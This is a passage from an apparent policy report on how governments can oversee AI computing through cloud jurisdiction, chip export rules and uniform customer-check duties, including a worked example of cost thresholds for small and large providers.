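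A public centre can give its government better control than a commercial cloud does. Researchers usually have to describe a project before they receive a large allocation, so the centre learns what the work is for and can refuse it or attach terms. But a developer that dislikes the terms can rent commercially, and a public centre with 0.12 per cent of the world's compute has little bargaining power.

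Governments can gain some control over AI computing without owning the hardware, because their territorial jurisdiction covers a data centre in Frankfurt whether its owner is American or German. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted 34 cloud regions in the EU in October 2023, of which only 11 offered AI chips. Attracting more chips may therefore increase European control as much as changing who owns them.

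### Whether cut-offs drive computing away

Critics of compute controls often argue that the controls are self-defeating. When a state exploits its control over a network's hub, which Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence, other states have a reason to build alternatives to that hub. If this is right, each cut-off gives the state some control now but reduces the control it will have later.

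In Europe, the visible moves away from the largest cloud providers have mostly involved office software rather than AI. In 2025, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source German package. The change protects the court's email and documents, but it does not move any AI chips out of American control. The three largest providers had 61 per cent of worldwide cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the same share as three years earlier.

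American firms have also changed their products in response to fears of a cut-off. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with separate German companies and staff who live in the EU. Its ultimate owner is still American, so a customer that moves there from Amazon's ordinary cloud stays within reach of US law.

A European-owned cloud makes more difference, but it almost certainly buys its AI chips from Nvidia or another American designer. The table compares how the US government can pressure each kind of provider.

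| Provider | Stop service to a customer quickly | Obtain customer records | Withhold future chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud in Germany | Yes, if a US law applies to the customer | Yes, under the CLOUD Act | Yes |
| European cloud or public centre with US chips | Only through export rules on the chips, and slowly | Harder, unless the firm is also subject to US jurisdiction | Yes |
| Chinese cloud with Chinese chips | No practical means | No practical means | It has no US chips to lose |

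Moving to a European provider protects a customer against a sudden American order, but not against a gradual loss of access to new chips. The United States mainly loses visibility, because BIS would have to rely on what the German operator and its suppliers found out. It can still deny some access, because the November 2026 rule requires a licence to rent the Beijing company more than 757 H100s in Germany, just as in Malaysia.

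China is the best evidence for the critics. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese-made chips supply about a third of the combined computing power located in China and rented abroad by Chinese companies. The American controls are not the only cause, since Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before them, but they gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy chips that many of them considered inferior. Europe has had no comparable loss of access and has no chipmaker that could replace Nvidia on this scale.

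The argument is therefore stronger for controls that deny access than for those that only increase visibility, and stronger for chips than for clouds. A company that loses its supply has to find another, whereas proving its identity usually costs much less than a new data centre. But the Microsoft cases suggest that even a few abrupt cut-offs can damage trust among customers who were not the intended targets.

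### The same duties for every provider

If the market becomes less concentrated, a government could try to preserve oversight by placing the same duties on every provider above a certain size. Gatekeeper rules, by contrast, apply only to firms the regulator has named. That makes sense for competition policy, since small firms have little market power to abuse, but it would be a poor model for compute controls, because a small firm can rent a thousand chips to a restricted customer as easily as a large one can.

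The size threshold is hard to set. A hypothetical market has 10 million AI chips and three kinds of provider. Each chip rents for $1.60 an hour and is rented 80 per cent of the time. Checking customers and filing reports costs every provider $1 million a year, an invented figure that is probably too low for the largest firms.

| Chips per provider | Number of providers | Chips in total | Annual revenue of each | Cost as a share of revenue |
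|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 5 million | $11.2 billion | 0.009% |
| 80,000 | 50 | 4 million | $897 million | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | $11.2 million | 8.9% |

If the duties start at 50,000 chips, they apply to only 55 firms but cover 90 per cent of compute, at trivial cost to each firm. That would be enough to show who runs the biggest projects. But the Beijing company could switch to any of the thousand exempt providers, each of which has exactly as many chips as the company needs. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 chips would close that gap, but would cost a small provider almost 9 per cent of its revenue. Many small providers could not afford that, and some would sell themselves to larger firms, restoring some of the concentration that competition policy was trying to reduce.

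A better design ties the duty to the size of the rental. For example, every provider, however small, could be required to investigate any customer that wants more than 500 chips. A provider with a thousand chips could have only one such customer at a time. Reviewing four in a year would cost it $80,000 at the earlier figure of $20,000 per review, or 0.7 per cent of its revenue. Small providers could also buy the checks from a specialist rather than hire their own investigators.

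A customer could respond by renting 400 chips from each of three providers, so the regulator would also need brief records of smaller rentals. It would still have a thousand firms to inspect instead of 55, so it would probably have to sample the small ones and rely on heavy penalties.

The November 2026 rule already has part of this design, since it has no exemption based on a data centre's size. But because it adds together the chips rented by all restricted customers, even a small operator has to ask who owns customers that rent only a few chips. Exempting rentals below a set size from this check would spare operators some of that work, but a restricted company could then avoid the check by dividing its order among subsidiaries.

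Uniform duties also apply only within the jurisdiction that imposes them. A British rule could treat Amazon and a ten-person start-up alike in London but have no effect on a German or Malaysian provider. If Britain made switching providers cheaper while its neighbours required no customer checks, the customers most anxious to avoid checks would be among the first to transfer their data abroad for free.
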